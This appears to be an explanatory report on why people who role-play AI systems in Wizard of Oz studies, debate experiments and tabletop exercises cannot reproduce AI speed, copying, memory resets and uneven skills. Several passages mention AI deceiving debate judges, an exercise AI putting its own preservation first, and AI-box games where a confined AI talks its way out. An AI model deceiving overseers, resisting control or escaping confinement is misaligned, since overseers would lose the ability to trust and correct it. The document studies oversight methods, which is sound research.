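# What people cannot reproduce when they play the part of an AI: speed, copies, memory, uneven skills and the lack of a lasting self

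## Why people are asked to play AI systems

Researchers, designers and the organisers of policy games sometimes have a person play the part of an AI system because the system does not exist yet, costs too much to build for a single test, or is hard to study directly. This report calls the person the role-player and the system they represent, present or future, the target system. What people can learn about the target system from such a study depends on how closely the role-player matches it. In some respects the two cannot match, however good the acting is, because a person thinks at a human pace, cannot be copied and cannot forget on command.

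The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) noticed the mismatch in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, before any AI existed for people to play. The paper proposes an imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human being while an interrogator questions it by typed messages. Turing argued that a man pretending to be the machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. The paper's sample dialogue includes such arithmetic. When the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, the reply comes after about 30 seconds and is 105621, which is 100 too low.

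Turing used the example of a man pretending to be a machine to explain an objection to the imitation game. The man would fail, but nobody would conclude that men cannot think. A machine's failure to pass for a man might be just as uninformative, since machines may do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing called this objection very strong and answered it only in part, by saying that it no longer matters if someone does build a machine that plays the game well.

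That answer applies only to machines that imitate people. A machine that passes for a person succeeds whatever goes on inside it, but if Turing is right, a person who plays a machine will fail. The failure may also be harder to spot than in Turing's example. An interrogator in 1950 knew that computers add quickly and correctly, but people who watch someone play a future AI system have nothing to compare the performance with.

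### Three settings

Designers of computer systems were the first to make a regular method of having people play the machine. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person, the wizard, produces the responses of a supposed computer system while a test user works with it. *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (Schlögl, Doherty and Luz, 2024) traces the practice to 1971, when Erdmann and Neal tested the idea of a self-service airline ticket kiosk. In the essay *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, Kelley recalls coining the name around 1980 at Johns Hopkins University, during dissertation work on a calendar program that was meant to understand typed English. Kelley sat behind a curtain, interpreted what users typed and kept extending the program's dictionary until the program no longer needed help. After 16 trials it recognised more than 90% of the input.

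People were usually asked to play AI systems because the technology a study needed did not yet work well enough. Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz (1983), in *Composing letters with a simulated listening typewriter*, wanted to know whether people could write letters with a machine that displayed their words as they spoke. Speech recognition was not good enough to test this, so the experimenters simulated it, with vocabularies of 1,000 words, 5,000 words or no limit. Some versions were at least as good as handwriting or dictation, even on first use. In a partial replication, *Listening typewriter simulation studies*, the human operator used a shorthand machine instead of an ordinary keyboard. A trained operator can keep up with speech on a shorthand machine, but few typists can on a keyboard. The slowness Turing described is a practical problem in these studies. When Schlögl and colleagues interviewed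 20 people who had run Wizard of Oz studies, nine mentioned delays on the wizard's side, more than mentioned any other difficulty.

Researchers still use this method, even for kinds of AI that already exist. Liang, Barik and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, studied software that operates websites on a user's behalf. They had reviewed eleven such agents, but in one part of the study a researcher played a mock agent. Twenty users each gave it six tasks through a chat window, either booking a holiday rental or shopping online, and the tasks included ambiguous requests, errors and high stakes. Using a human wizard presumably made it easier to present every user with the same difficult situations. In *PAPEL* (2026), a study of parents who teach English to preschool children through play, a graduate student played the AI assistant and could look things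 up with real AI tools during the session. Such a test is useful to designers only under certain conditions, one of which is that a real system could later do what the wizard did.

Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want, uses role-players more openly. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) makes the clearest case for doing so. It discusses debate, a proposed way of training AI systems to be truthful, in which two systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that the most convincing argument will also be the honest one. That depends heavily on how well people judge debates, which is a question for psychology. In 2019 nobody could test it with machines, because models could not hold a real debate in ordinary language. Irving and Askell therefore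 proposed replacing both machine debaters with people, finding out how to run debates well, and applying the lessons once machines were able to debate. They described this as a variant of the Wizard of Oz technique in which the judge knows that the debaters are human.

Irving and Askell also warned that results from human players might not carry over to AI systems. In one informal version, two people argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the judge could check a single pixel. The honest player usually won. But a judge could break the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, since a human liar struggles to invent details that quickly and an AI system might not. Irving and Askell listed other "tells", such as tone of voice, eye contact and the extra time it takes to construct a plausible lie. They worried mainly that experiments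 would make an alignment method appear to work when it does not. If people lie badly because they lack practice or dislike lying, the honest player wins in the laboratory for a reason that would not apply to a machine trained to win. They called the step from human debaters to future AI debaters "a hard ask", and thought that comparisons between two forms of debate might carry over better than a verdict on debate itself.

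*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment close to this proposal. Nineteen people, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, served as debaters and judges. The debaters, who stood in for powerful future AI, had read a science fiction story that the judge had not. Each defended one of two answers to a question about it, using arguments and short quotations. The judge saw the latest speeches only after both sides had submitted them, because the dishonest debater often took longer. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases.

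The same study shows what the human role-players added. When GPT-4, then a leading model, took the expert's place, judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with a single expert, no detectable difference. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. A dishonest human expert fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for a dishonest GPT-4. An experiment using only the AI of 2023 would have found no benefit from debate, while the skilled human debaters suggested how better AI debaters might change the result. This evidence is limited because Michael and colleagues could not rule out a strong dishonest strategy that their students never found, and because their experts' only advantage over the judge was having read the story.

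The remaining setting is the tabletop exercise, a role-playing game in which people act out a scenario in rounds under a facilitator. Many exercises about AI have no AI role. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three in which senior German, Dutch and French officials played Cabinet members facing a simulated crisis. Officials are well placed to play politicians, but playing an AI is harder. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in an exercise based on AI 2027, a forecast in which AI systems speed up their own development and become superhuman by the end of 2027. There were about a dozen people at the table, including a US President and a Chief of Staff. A dice roll determined that the AI would put its own preservation ahead of humanity's good.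 Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, during which the AI was supposed to grow steadily more capable. Adler's own abilities stayed the same, and he expected that a real superintelligence would have come up with better plans throughout.

### What models have taken over

Part of Irving and Askell's 2019 argument for human debaters no longer holds. Language models can now argue at length and well enough to change people's minds, so researchers can study how human judges cope with machine debaters without asking anyone to imitate a machine. Two 2026 papers used models to study the kind of question that Irving and Askell raised. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of every debate, and collected 507 decisions from human judges across five experiments. In the basic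 set-up, the judges' accuracy on little-known scientific and technical topics rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had models argue over who committed the crime in short detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches with rhetorical devices such as needless jargon or hidden fallacies. Among 369 participants, these devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

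However, a current model cannot directly show how a much more capable one would behave. Carro and colleagues want to know how people can oversee systems that surpass human intelligence, and Claude Opus 4.5 is a stand-in for those systems just as the New York students were. Any player would also be a stand-in for the superintelligence in Adler's exercise, or for a product that exists only as a design. Researchers in these cases have to choose among imperfect substitutes, and a person is often the cheapest and most flexible. A person can also improvise in a room full of other people, which suits a game about negotiation. The choice between a person and a present-day model depends partly on how well each reasons and partly on their very different situations, which Adler's remark about better plans leaves out.

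### How a language model runs

The weights of a model are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model responds to any input. They are stored in a computer file, which anyone who has it can copy exactly. An instance is one running process of the model, with its own input and working memory. A single set of weights can run as many instances at once as the hardware allows. In the debates that Carro and colleagues generated, the two opponents were instances of one model, with the same weights but different instructions about which answer to defend.

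Language models read and write text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. An instance's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once, and serves as its working memory. The stories in the New York experiment averaged 27,700 characters, or about 6,300 tokens by Michael and colleagues' count. The version of GPT-4 they used had a context window of 32,000 tokens, enough for about five such stories. It therefore had every sentence of a story available word for word, while the human debaters had to go back to the page to find a quotation.

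A reset starts an instance again with none of what earlier instances learned. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so anything a conversation adds is held in the context window or in notes saved by the surrounding software, and an operator can clear both. When Liu and colleagues screened their detective debates, they had six models judge every debate, each time with an empty context, so that having seen the plain version could not affect a model's verdict on the manipulated one. They could not reset people, so each human participant judged only one debate, and the researchers needed hundreds of participants.

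### Situation and intelligence

Copying and resetting are cognitive affordances, which are things a mind can do because of its situation rather than its intelligence. The word "affordance" comes from the psychology of perception, where it means something an environment allows an animal to do. For example, a chair allows sitting for an adult but not for a horse, regardless of how intelligent the horse is.

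An AI system can be worse than people at a task and still do it in ways they cannot. In 2023, GPT-4 was a worse debater than the students, and judges gave it lower ratings for its evidence and for how well it engaged with its opponent's arguments. Yet it could have conducted all of its debates at the same time, and begun each with no memory of the others, which no student could do. Even a role-player who was exactly as intelligent as the target system, and could answer any single question equally well given enough time, would still be one person in a 30-minute round at Adler's table, thinking at human speed, remembering the previous round and going home afterwards. Choosing a cleverer role-player would improve the plans but would not remove these differences.

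Turing explained digital computers by comparing them to a human clerk who follows a book of fixed rules and has unlimited paper. Such a clerk could in principle work through a language model's calculations by hand and produce the same words. But each token takes billions of multiplications, more than the clerk could finish in a lifetime.

Five differences between a role-player and the AI system they play matter most. The first four below concern what the system may be able to do, and the last concerns what the person brings to the role.

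- Serial speed is the number of dependent steps of thought, each of which needs the result of the one before, that a single instance or person completes in a given time, and an AI system may complete far more of them in an hour than a person can.
- An AI system can run as many instances with identical weights, while the role-player is one person.
- An operator can reset an instance, and the instance has the exact text in its context window to work from, whereas people can neither erase what they have learned nor recall long texts word for word.
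- AI systems tend to have a jagged profile, a set of skills far above human level in some tasks and below it in others that people find easier, and a person's strengths and weaknesses fall in different places.
- An instance may begin and end with a single task, but a role-player has a past, a reputation and a life after the game, and these can influence how the role-player acts.

An AI's uneven skills differ from the other features because they are a matter of ability rather than situation. They belong with the others because a generally cleverer role-player could not reproduce them either.

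## How a performance can be too capable and not capable enough at once

A person who plays an AI system is usually better than the system at some things and worse at others, within the same session. The researcher who played a booking agent for Liang and colleagues presumably compared holiday rentals more slowly than software could, but was quicker to see what a customer really wanted. Even if such differences balance out and the performance is about right on average, it can still lead people to the wrong conclusions.

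A shortfall is the amount by which a role-player is less capable than the target system at something. A surplus is an ability the role-player fails to hide and the target system doesn't have. Better acting cannot reduce a shortfall, because pretending to read faster doesn't make anyone read faster. It can in principle reduce a surplus, since a person who understands a hint can act as if they missed it. Most role-players will have some of each, because AI systems have uneven abilities and people are good at different things than they are.

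### A simple model

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *h* be the role-player's level in some ability *i*, and *t* the target system's level, both on a scale from 0 to 100. Let *c* be the share of any excess ability that the role-player manages to suppress, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). Then:

- shortfall in ability *i* = max(0, *t* − *h*)
- surplus in ability *i* = (1 − *c*) × max(0, *h* − *t*)

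The level the audience sees is *t* minus the shortfall plus the surplus. For any single ability, at least one of the two is zero, so a performance with both kinds of error is too capable in some abilities and not capable enough in others. Here is how that might look for a person playing a rental agent.

| Ability | Target system (*t*) | Role-player (*h*) | Share suppressed (*c*) | Shortfall | Surplus | Level the customer sees |
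| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing listings quickly | 90 | 50 | none to suppress | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Recalling the exact terms of a listing | 80 | 60 | none to suppress | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Understanding hints | 40 | 90 | 0.2 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Noticing its own mistakes | 50 | 90 | 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 70 |
| Average | 65 | 72.5 | | 15 | 15 | 65 |

The performance differs from the target system by at least 20 points on every ability, and typically by 30. Comparing only their overall scores would hide these differences, because both average 65.

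Suppose a customer asks for somewhere quiet for her mother, who has just had a hip operation. The role-player realises that stairs will be a problem, looks through a dozen listings and suggests a ground-floor flat. In the same time, the real system would compare 2,000 listings, quote the cancellation terms exactly and suggest a quiet fourth-floor flat with no lift. A designer who had watched only the role-player might mistakenly add a progress bar to make the wait bearable and decide that the agent needn't ask what the mother can manage.

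The model leaves out at least two effects. Holding back one ability takes attention and can make a person worse at others. People may also hold back too much and perform below the system they are playing, even in an ability where they are better than it. Experiments on people who fake an impairment suggest that both happen.

### Conditions for a useful simulation

Engineers building speech systems ran into these problems decades ago. *Simulating speech systems* (Fraser and Gilbert, 1991) reviewed the Wizard of Oz technique and suggested a general method for it. *Design by simulation*, a chapter in the 1997 EAGLES handbook on spoken language systems, cites that review and gives three conditions a simulation must meet to be useful.

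The first condition is that a person must be able to imitate the system realistically, given human limits. If the future system will do a lot of work on a database, for example, there is little point in an unconstrained simulation, because no wizard can do that work in a realistic time. In the terms used here, the wizard must not fall seriously short in anything the task requires. Pettersson and Wik (2014), in *Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud*, a review of four decades of such studies, give action games as an example that fails this condition. Some of these games depend on the computer being quicker than the player, which a human wizard is not.

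The second condition is that the experimenters can specify in detail, before they start, how the future system will behave. This mainly concerns surplus ability, since wizards cannot hold themselves back to a level that nobody has stated. *Design by simulation* notes that the specification often has to be more detailed than the one needed to build the system. For example, a wizard has to know which words a speech recogniser will get wrong in order to reproduce its errors, but an engineer can build the recogniser without knowing this.

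This is circular, because experimenters often run the simulation to find out what the specification should be. The handbook's solution is to work in rounds. The wizard begins with nearly full human abilities, the experimenters use the results to write a first specification, and the wizard follows it in the next round. In practice, two or three rounds are likely to be enough. This works when engineers know roughly what they will be able to build, but it helps much less with a system many years away, because there is nothing for the rounds to converge on.

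In *Wizard of Oz Studies* (1993), Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg did not ask their wizards to imitate particular limits. They thought nobody could say with much certainty what future language technology would be able to do. They also found it "extremely difficult to be consistent" when playing an agent with limited ability. When their team simulated a system that gave advice, the wizard struggled to give the same answer to similar questions from different users, or even from the same user. Some applications needed 20 to 40 pilot studies before the team was satisfied with the scenario and the simulation.

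They also wrote that computers are rigid where people are flexible, produce text quickly where people type slowly, and never make small mistakes such as spelling errors. Part of this list is now out of date. A language model still produces text faster than a wizard, but it isn't rigid, since it can handle almost any wording and may answer the same question differently on different occasions. A wizard trained to act like a computer of 1993 would therefore not behave like a language model.

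The third condition is that users must keep believing they are dealing with a computer. This matters when they would speak differently to a person, but their belief does not show that the simulation is accurate. In the first series of studies by Dahlbäck and colleagues, no participant suspected a human operator. Some were pleasantly surprised by how capable the system was, but none thought such a system improbable. So users may well not notice when a simulation is far more capable than the system it represents. This condition does not apply in a tabletop exercise, or in a debate experiment whose judge knows that the debaters are human, but the other two still do.

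Researchers have tended to restrict what wizards do but not what they understand, so a wizard with a fixed menu of replies still uses full human understanding to choose among them. In a 2012 review of 54 Wizard of Oz experiments with robots, Riek found that 90.7% limited what the wizard could say or do, but only 11% limited what the wizard could recognise. Only two experiments (3.7%) reported measuring the wizard's errors.

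*Wizundry* (Hu, Yen and colleagues, 2023) describes an example from earlier work on a cooking assistant. Users who were ready for the next step often said something vague like "okay" instead of asking for it. The wizard understood and moved on, though computers had not mastered such cues. Pettersson and Wik mention a teacher who, while playing the part of educational software, began to chat with the test user in too human a way. They point out that a wizard who outperforms the intended system is simulating a different one.

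### Why a wizard cannot be wrong 5% of the time

Some limits are hard to act even when the specification is exact. To imitate a speech recogniser that gets 95% of words right, the wizard has to fail on a random 5% of words, including words the system is supposed to know. *Design by simulation* calls this "an almost impossible task".

A person who is trying to fail about once in every 20 words will probably space the failures too evenly, because two in a row, or none for several sentences, feels like a mistake. If each word independently has a 5% chance of failing, a hundred words will contain five failures on average, but the standard deviation is about 2.2, so anything from one to nine would be unremarkable. The gaps between failures also vary widely. One failure in 20 comes straight after another, and about one in eight is followed by at least 40 correct words.

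The wizard also understands the sentence before deciding which word to miss. A recogniser fails on a word because of how it sounds, whether or not the rest of the sentence depends on it. A person who has heard "I want to fly to Boston on Tuesday" knows that the conversation depends on "Boston" much more than on "want", and it is hard to ignore that when choosing an error. The wizard must also make this choice while listening, working out a reply and sending it. Even an error rate of exactly 5% would not be enough, because real recognisers confuse some words more than others, and specifications rarely describe these errors in enough detail for anyone to copy them.

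A changing error rate is even harder to simulate. Recognisers for the general public may adapt to each speaker and make fewer errors as a conversation goes on, which the handbook calls "virtually impossible" for a wizard to imitate. Suppose the rate falls steadily from 8% to 2% over 200 words. The wizard would have to produce about four errors in the first 50 words and one or two in the last 50, all at random. Chance alone moves a 50-word count by one or two, so the wizard could not tell from the running count whether the error rate was falling as planned.

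Wizards can make an occasional deliberate mistake. One of the researchers interviewed by Schlögl and colleagues described getting better at this with practice, and throwing in an error or a misrecognition "from time to time". Seven of their 20 interviewees named consistent behaviour as a challenge, and two named simulating errors. Experimenters can learn how users recover from a misunderstanding with a few deliberate mistakes, but to learn how many users would give up on a system that is wrong 5% of the time, they need software to generate the errors. The same applies when someone plays a language model that answers some type of question correctly 95% of the time.

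### Healthy people who fake an impairment

Neuropsychologists can compare an imitation with the original, which the audience for a role-played future AI cannot do. They often assess people who claim compensation for memory loss or brain injury, some of whom are faking. To learn how to detect this, they ask healthy volunteers to fake the same condition, and they can compare these volunteers with real patients. The volunteers are role-players who must hide much of their ability.

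It is hard to fake a particular score, even when the target is known. In *A Laboratory Word Memory Test Analogue Differentiates Intentional Feigning from True Responding* (Shelley-Tremblay, Eyer and Hill, 2019), volunteers faked a mild brain injury on a word-recognition test. They learned beforehand that people with brain injuries get roughly 40% to 60% of answers right, but their own average scores ranged from 57% to 78%.

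More often, people who fake an inability overdo it. In a forced-choice test, the examinee picks one of two answers to every question and guesses if necessary. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) explain in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that someone who really cannot remember will score around 50%, the level of chance. People who are faking tend to avoid the right answer on purpose, which can put their score below chance. But a substantial proportion deliberately answer at random, and the test doesn't detect them.

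*Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering* (Schindler, Kissler and colleagues, 2013) reports results from a forced-choice memory test with 50 questions. One of the 20 healthy people asked to fake memory problems got only 6 right. Someone with no memory of the material would average 25 by guessing, and would score 6 or lower about once in 60 million attempts. To do so badly, this person must have recognised most of the right answers and rejected them. The score was far too low for an amnesiac, and it also proved that the person's memory worked. This was an extreme case, since the group averaged 33.

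The most useful comparison for role-play comes from the other test in the same study. Participants looked at 20 faces for five seconds each, then saw them mixed with 20 new ones and said which they had seen before. Calling an old face new was a miss, and calling a new face old was a false alarm. Schindler and colleagues gave this test to 13 patients with dementia and to 51 people who were claiming compensation, 11 of whom they suspected of faking because of their forced-choice scores. Each person's overall score was the share of old faces they recognised minus the share of new faces they called old. The suspected fakers scored 0.35 and the dementia patients 0.41, so the two groups looked about equally impaired.

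The suspected fakers averaged 9.1 misses and 4.0 false alarms, while the patients averaged 4.7 misses and 6.9 false alarms. Schindler and colleagues think the fakers were following a naive theory of memory loss, in which everything seems new. In reality, many things seem vaguely familiar to people with memory disorders, so they say yes too often. These real data show the same pattern as the rental table, with similar totals made up of different errors. The comparison calls for caution because the group of suspected fakers was small, nobody knew for certain that they were faking, and the dementia patients were more than 20 years older on average.

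The second part of the study removed the uncertainty by telling 20 healthy people to fake the memory problems that come with depression, while another 20 did their best. The fakers averaged 9.7 misses, again far more than the dementia patients. But they also had 7.0 false alarms, about as many as the patients, so the shortage of false alarms seen in the first part did not recur. Their overall score was only 0.17. Real patients with depression and similar disorders had scored 0.68 in the first part, close to the 0.76 of the healthy people who were trying. The volunteers had therefore faked an impairment more severe than dementia when asked to fake a mild one.

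In *The Effects of Repeated Testing, Simulated Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) found that people faking a brain injury gave a performance that was too impaired in one respect and not impaired enough in another. Their 46 healthy volunteers first took a reaction test honestly in three weekly sessions. As letters flashed on a screen, they pressed one mouse button for a blue P and the other for anything else. For a fourth session, they were given a list of symptoms of mild head injury, including slow reactions, and warned to make their deficit look realistic. The researchers compared the volunteers with 26 military veterans who had suffered brain injuries, 22 of them mild.

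On a combined measure of performance, in which zero is normal and higher is worse, the volunteers averaged 3.73, compared with 0.44 for the patients with mild injuries and 1.33 for the four with severe injuries. The volunteers therefore appeared much more impaired than the people they were imitating. But the researchers also estimated how long each person took to make a decision, by timing a simple button press that required no decision and subtracting that from the time for the letter task. The decision took about 311 milliseconds for the mildly injured patients and 263 for the volunteers in their first honest session, but only 158 when the volunteers were faking. Faking had slowed their simple button presses more than their responses on the letter task, so they seemed to decide faster than when they were performing honestly.

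Woods and colleagues suggest that faking is a second task on top of the test. The more attention the test takes, the less is left for monitoring and adjusting the act, so the fake impairment shrinks as the work gets harder. They cite an earlier experiment that fits this explanation, in which people matched strings of one to ten letters. Healthy people who were trying took 750 milliseconds with one letter and about 230 more for each extra letter. Fakers took 2,000 milliseconds with one letter, but each extra letter slowed them no more than it slowed the people who were trying. Patients with brain injuries slowed more per letter. If the same applies to role-play, people playing an AI would find it hardest to hide abilities the AI lacks at the most demanding moments, which are often the ones researchers care about.

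People also fail to imitate what they do not know about. Someone with amnesia may not remember seeing a word, yet having seen it can still make it easier for them to complete the word from a few of its letters. Wagstaff, Parkes and Hanley (2001) note that brain-injured patients with amnesia typically do better on such a test than people simulating amnesia. Few healthy people know that this kind of memory can survive, so they fake its loss as well. People also exaggerate some deficits more than others. In *Feigning Adult ADHD on a Comprehensive Neuropsychological Test Battery* (2023), volunteers who pretended to have attention deficit hyperactivity disorder had more extreme scores than real patients in most areas. They stood out most on tests of selective attention, vigilance and inhibition, while tests of task switching barely separated the two groups.

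The size of the exaggeration probably does not carry over to people who play AI systems. Volunteers in these studies copy claimants, who gain from looking ill, whereas a wizard has no such motive and may have practised with a specification. It seems more likely that role-players, too, will act out their theory of the mind they are playing. Volunteers who had presumably met forgetful people still got the details of forgetting wrong. Someone who plays a future AI has nobody to observe and has to rely on forecasts, fiction and experience with current models.

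### What a success or a failure proves

When a person playing an AI succeeds at a task, this is evidence that the AI could succeed too only if the AI has every ability the person relied on, at the level the task requires. Being far better at something else does not make up for a missing ability. A system that reads a thousand times faster than a person but cannot take a hint will still fail at a task that depends on taking one. The AI might succeed at a task in some other way, but the person's success is not evidence of that.

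The New York experiment tested this inference in the sessions where the judge questioned a single expert. Dishonest human experts fooled the judge about three times as often as a dishonest GPT-4, then the leading AI model, so it would have been wrong to conclude from their success that the model could do as well. GPT-4 had access to the same story but lacked their skill at deception. In the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI-box games, a person playing a confined AI sometimes persuaded another player to release it. Inferring from these games that a real AI could do the same requires assuming that it would be at least as persuasive as the person was.

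If the role-player was no better than the target system at any ability that mattered, a success is strong evidence that the system should be able to do at least as well. Researchers can partly check this by going through the transcript, picking out the moments that decided the outcome and asking whether the system could have handled each one. Kelley's calendar study went further by testing the program itself, which gradually took over from the wizard until it was working alone.

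A role-player's failure does not show that the system would fail. The person may have fallen short in some ability that would have helped, perhaps one that nobody thought relevant. A person's inability to search a large database in a few seconds, for example, is no evidence that software cannot do it. To conclude that the AI would fail, one would have to rule out every such shortfall. That is much harder than checking a success, because the transcript of a failure contains only the approaches that the person tried.

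This asymmetry is awkward for safety research, where the reassuring result is usually that the role-player fails, as when a dishonest debater does not convince the judge or a person playing a rogue AI does not get past the safeguards. Irving and Askell had this kind of worry about human liars. A human attacker who gets through, using nothing that the AI would lack, shows that a safeguard is inadequate, but one who fails shows much less about whether it would stop an AI. Human role-players are therefore more useful for finding weak safeguards than for confirming that a safeguard is strong.

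Product designers have the opposite problem, because they hope for a success. Users may like a simulated assistant because of abilities of the human operator that no engineer can reproduce. Pettersson and Wik warn against giving a mock system functions that no real system could have. They accept this in early studies that explore a new idea, but want designers who plan to build the system soon to restrict the wizard to a reasonable level.

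A role-player is often worse than the target system at one ability a task requires and better at another. The person's success rate is then neither a lower nor an upper bound on the system's. If the person playing the rental agent satisfies 70% of customers, the real agent might satisfy more of them because it compares more listings, or fewer because it misses their hints. Testing the person with more customers would not show which.

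## Serial speed: how much thinking fits into an hour

The person playing the rental agent looked through a dozen listings, while real software could have compared 2,000. Some of that gap comes from how quickly each works, and some from how many listings software can examine at once. Serial speed, the number of dependent steps of thought completed in a given time, covers only the first. Planning a negotiation is mostly serial, because the best reply to a third offer depends on how the first two went. Comparing listings can mostly be done in parallel, since an agency could give 2,000 clerks one listing each.

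A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. An instance's output rate is therefore a reasonable first measure of its serial speed.

### Latency, throughput and clock speed

People use "speed" for at least three other things. One is latency, the delay before a response begins. *Comparison of Models*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures latency as the seconds until the first token of the answer arrives, including any time the model spends thinking first. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, Artificial Analysis' *Anthropic* lists delays of about 7 seconds at the lowest effort setting and 245 seconds at the highest. During the longer delay, the model is mostly writing tokens that are not part of the answer, so a model with high latency may be doing a lot of serial thinking.

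Throughput is the total output of all the instances an operator runs, and it can rise while each instance slows down. The chips that run most language models spend much of their time moving data from memory to the processor, so operators raise throughput by handling many users' requests in one batch. Goedecke, in *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference*, compares this to a bus, which moves more people per hour than a taxi but gets each of them there later. Beyond some point, adding chips makes a single response slower, because a model split across several ordinary chips has to synchronise them after every layer of the calculation, as the chip maker Cerebras (2026) explains.

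The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Superintelligence* (2014) that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. We can learn a lot from this comparison about what hardware might one day do, but little about how fast a present-day model thinks. A processor at that speed runs roughly 40 million cycles in the time a typical leading model takes to write one word, and a neuron could fire at most 80 times in the time a person takes to say one. The model therefore writes only about 20 times as fast as a person speaks.

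### How fast models write

In February 2026, according to Goedecke, the leading coding models from Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote about 65 tokens a second. Anthropic sold a fast mode that ran Claude Opus 4.6 at about 170 tokens a second. OpenAI offered more than 1,000, but only from GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller model that got confused in ways the full version did not. When the software developer Willison asked both OpenAI models to draw a pelican on a bicycle, Spark's pelican looked like an orange duck merged with the bicycle, and the full model drew a much better one.

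The ordinary rate has hardly changed since then, although the models have become much more capable. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis measured 54 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 69 for Claude Fable 5.1. The last two figures slightly understate the models' writing speed, because Artificial Analysis divides the number of tokens by the total request time, including the initial delay.

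Buyers can now get a large speed-up without accepting a worse model. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most intelligent model, could write up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard rate. Cerebras, whose chips run this mode, says it uses the same weights and numerical precision as the standard version. In October, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reported a similar mode for GPT-6 Astra at up to eight times its standard speed, which would be about 430 tokens a second. Moderate speed-ups have also become cheaper. In February, Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a model that ran 2.5 times as fast. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* page now offers up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the normal price.

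The "up to" figures are maximums, so typical speeds may be lower. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* page lists a median of 84 tokens a second on live traffic for fast mode, a smaller speed-up. That is only about 1.6 times the standard rate that Artificial Analysis measured.

At three quarters of a word per token, one token a second is 45 words a minute. People speak at about 150 words a minute.

| Model and mode | Tokens a second | Words a minute | Multiple of speech |
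| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 54 | 2,400 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 65 | 2,900 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | 170 | 7,700 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 34,000 | 225 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 1,200 | 54,000 | 360 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, on a chip built for it | 17,000 | 765,000 | 5,100 |

Llama 3.1 8B, in the last row, is a small model from 2024. A start-up built its design directly into a chip, which makes the model extremely fast but no more capable.

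A single instance generating 65 tokens a second writes about 175,000 words in an hour, roughly the length of two novels. A person talking without a break for an hour says about 9,000.

### Why 20 times the words is not 20 times the thought

A role-player who assumes that the target system thinks 20 times as fast as a person will find it hard to defend either the speed assumed for the system or the speed assumed for the person.

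A model's token count does not directly measure how much thinking it has done, because the number of tokens it needs for a given result varies enormously. Artificial Analysis scores models on an index that combines nine tests, including coding, science and office work. At its lowest effort setting, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 54 and takes 5.5 minutes per task. At a higher setting it scores 62 and takes 15.1 minutes, and at the highest it scores 65 and takes 41.8 minutes. The first ten or so extra minutes add eight points, and the next 27 or so add three. A person playing this model for an hour would have to know whether to complete about eleven tasks fairly well or about one and a half very well.

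A better model can also reach the same quality with much less writing. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49 at its highest effort and took 21.8 minutes per task, so the newer model at its lowest effort did better in a quarter of the time. The effect is even clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which write at nearly the same standard rate, so comparing their tokens per second would miss the difference in how long they take to finish a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports simulated completion times on OSWorld 2.0, a test of whether a model can operate a computer. Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

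Goedecke found the fast but less capable Spark model not very useful, and argued that a sixfold gain in speed does not make up for 20% more mistakes, because users spend most of their time dealing with mistakes. Speed would not make up for an AI's mistakes in a game either, if its plans went wrong in ways that took weeks to repair.

Speech is a poor measure of human thought because so much thinking goes unspoken. For *The Rate of Inner Speech* (1990), the psychologist Rodney Korba had people solve short verbal problems in their heads, then spell out their reasoning in full, as if for somebody else. Korba estimated that their inner speech ran at the equivalent of more than 4,000 words a minute, or almost 90 tokens a second, which would make people faster than an ordinary leading model. The method overstates the speed, because the spelled-out version contains many words that nobody actually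 thought. But the result shows that the ratio of 20 depends heavily on what one counts.

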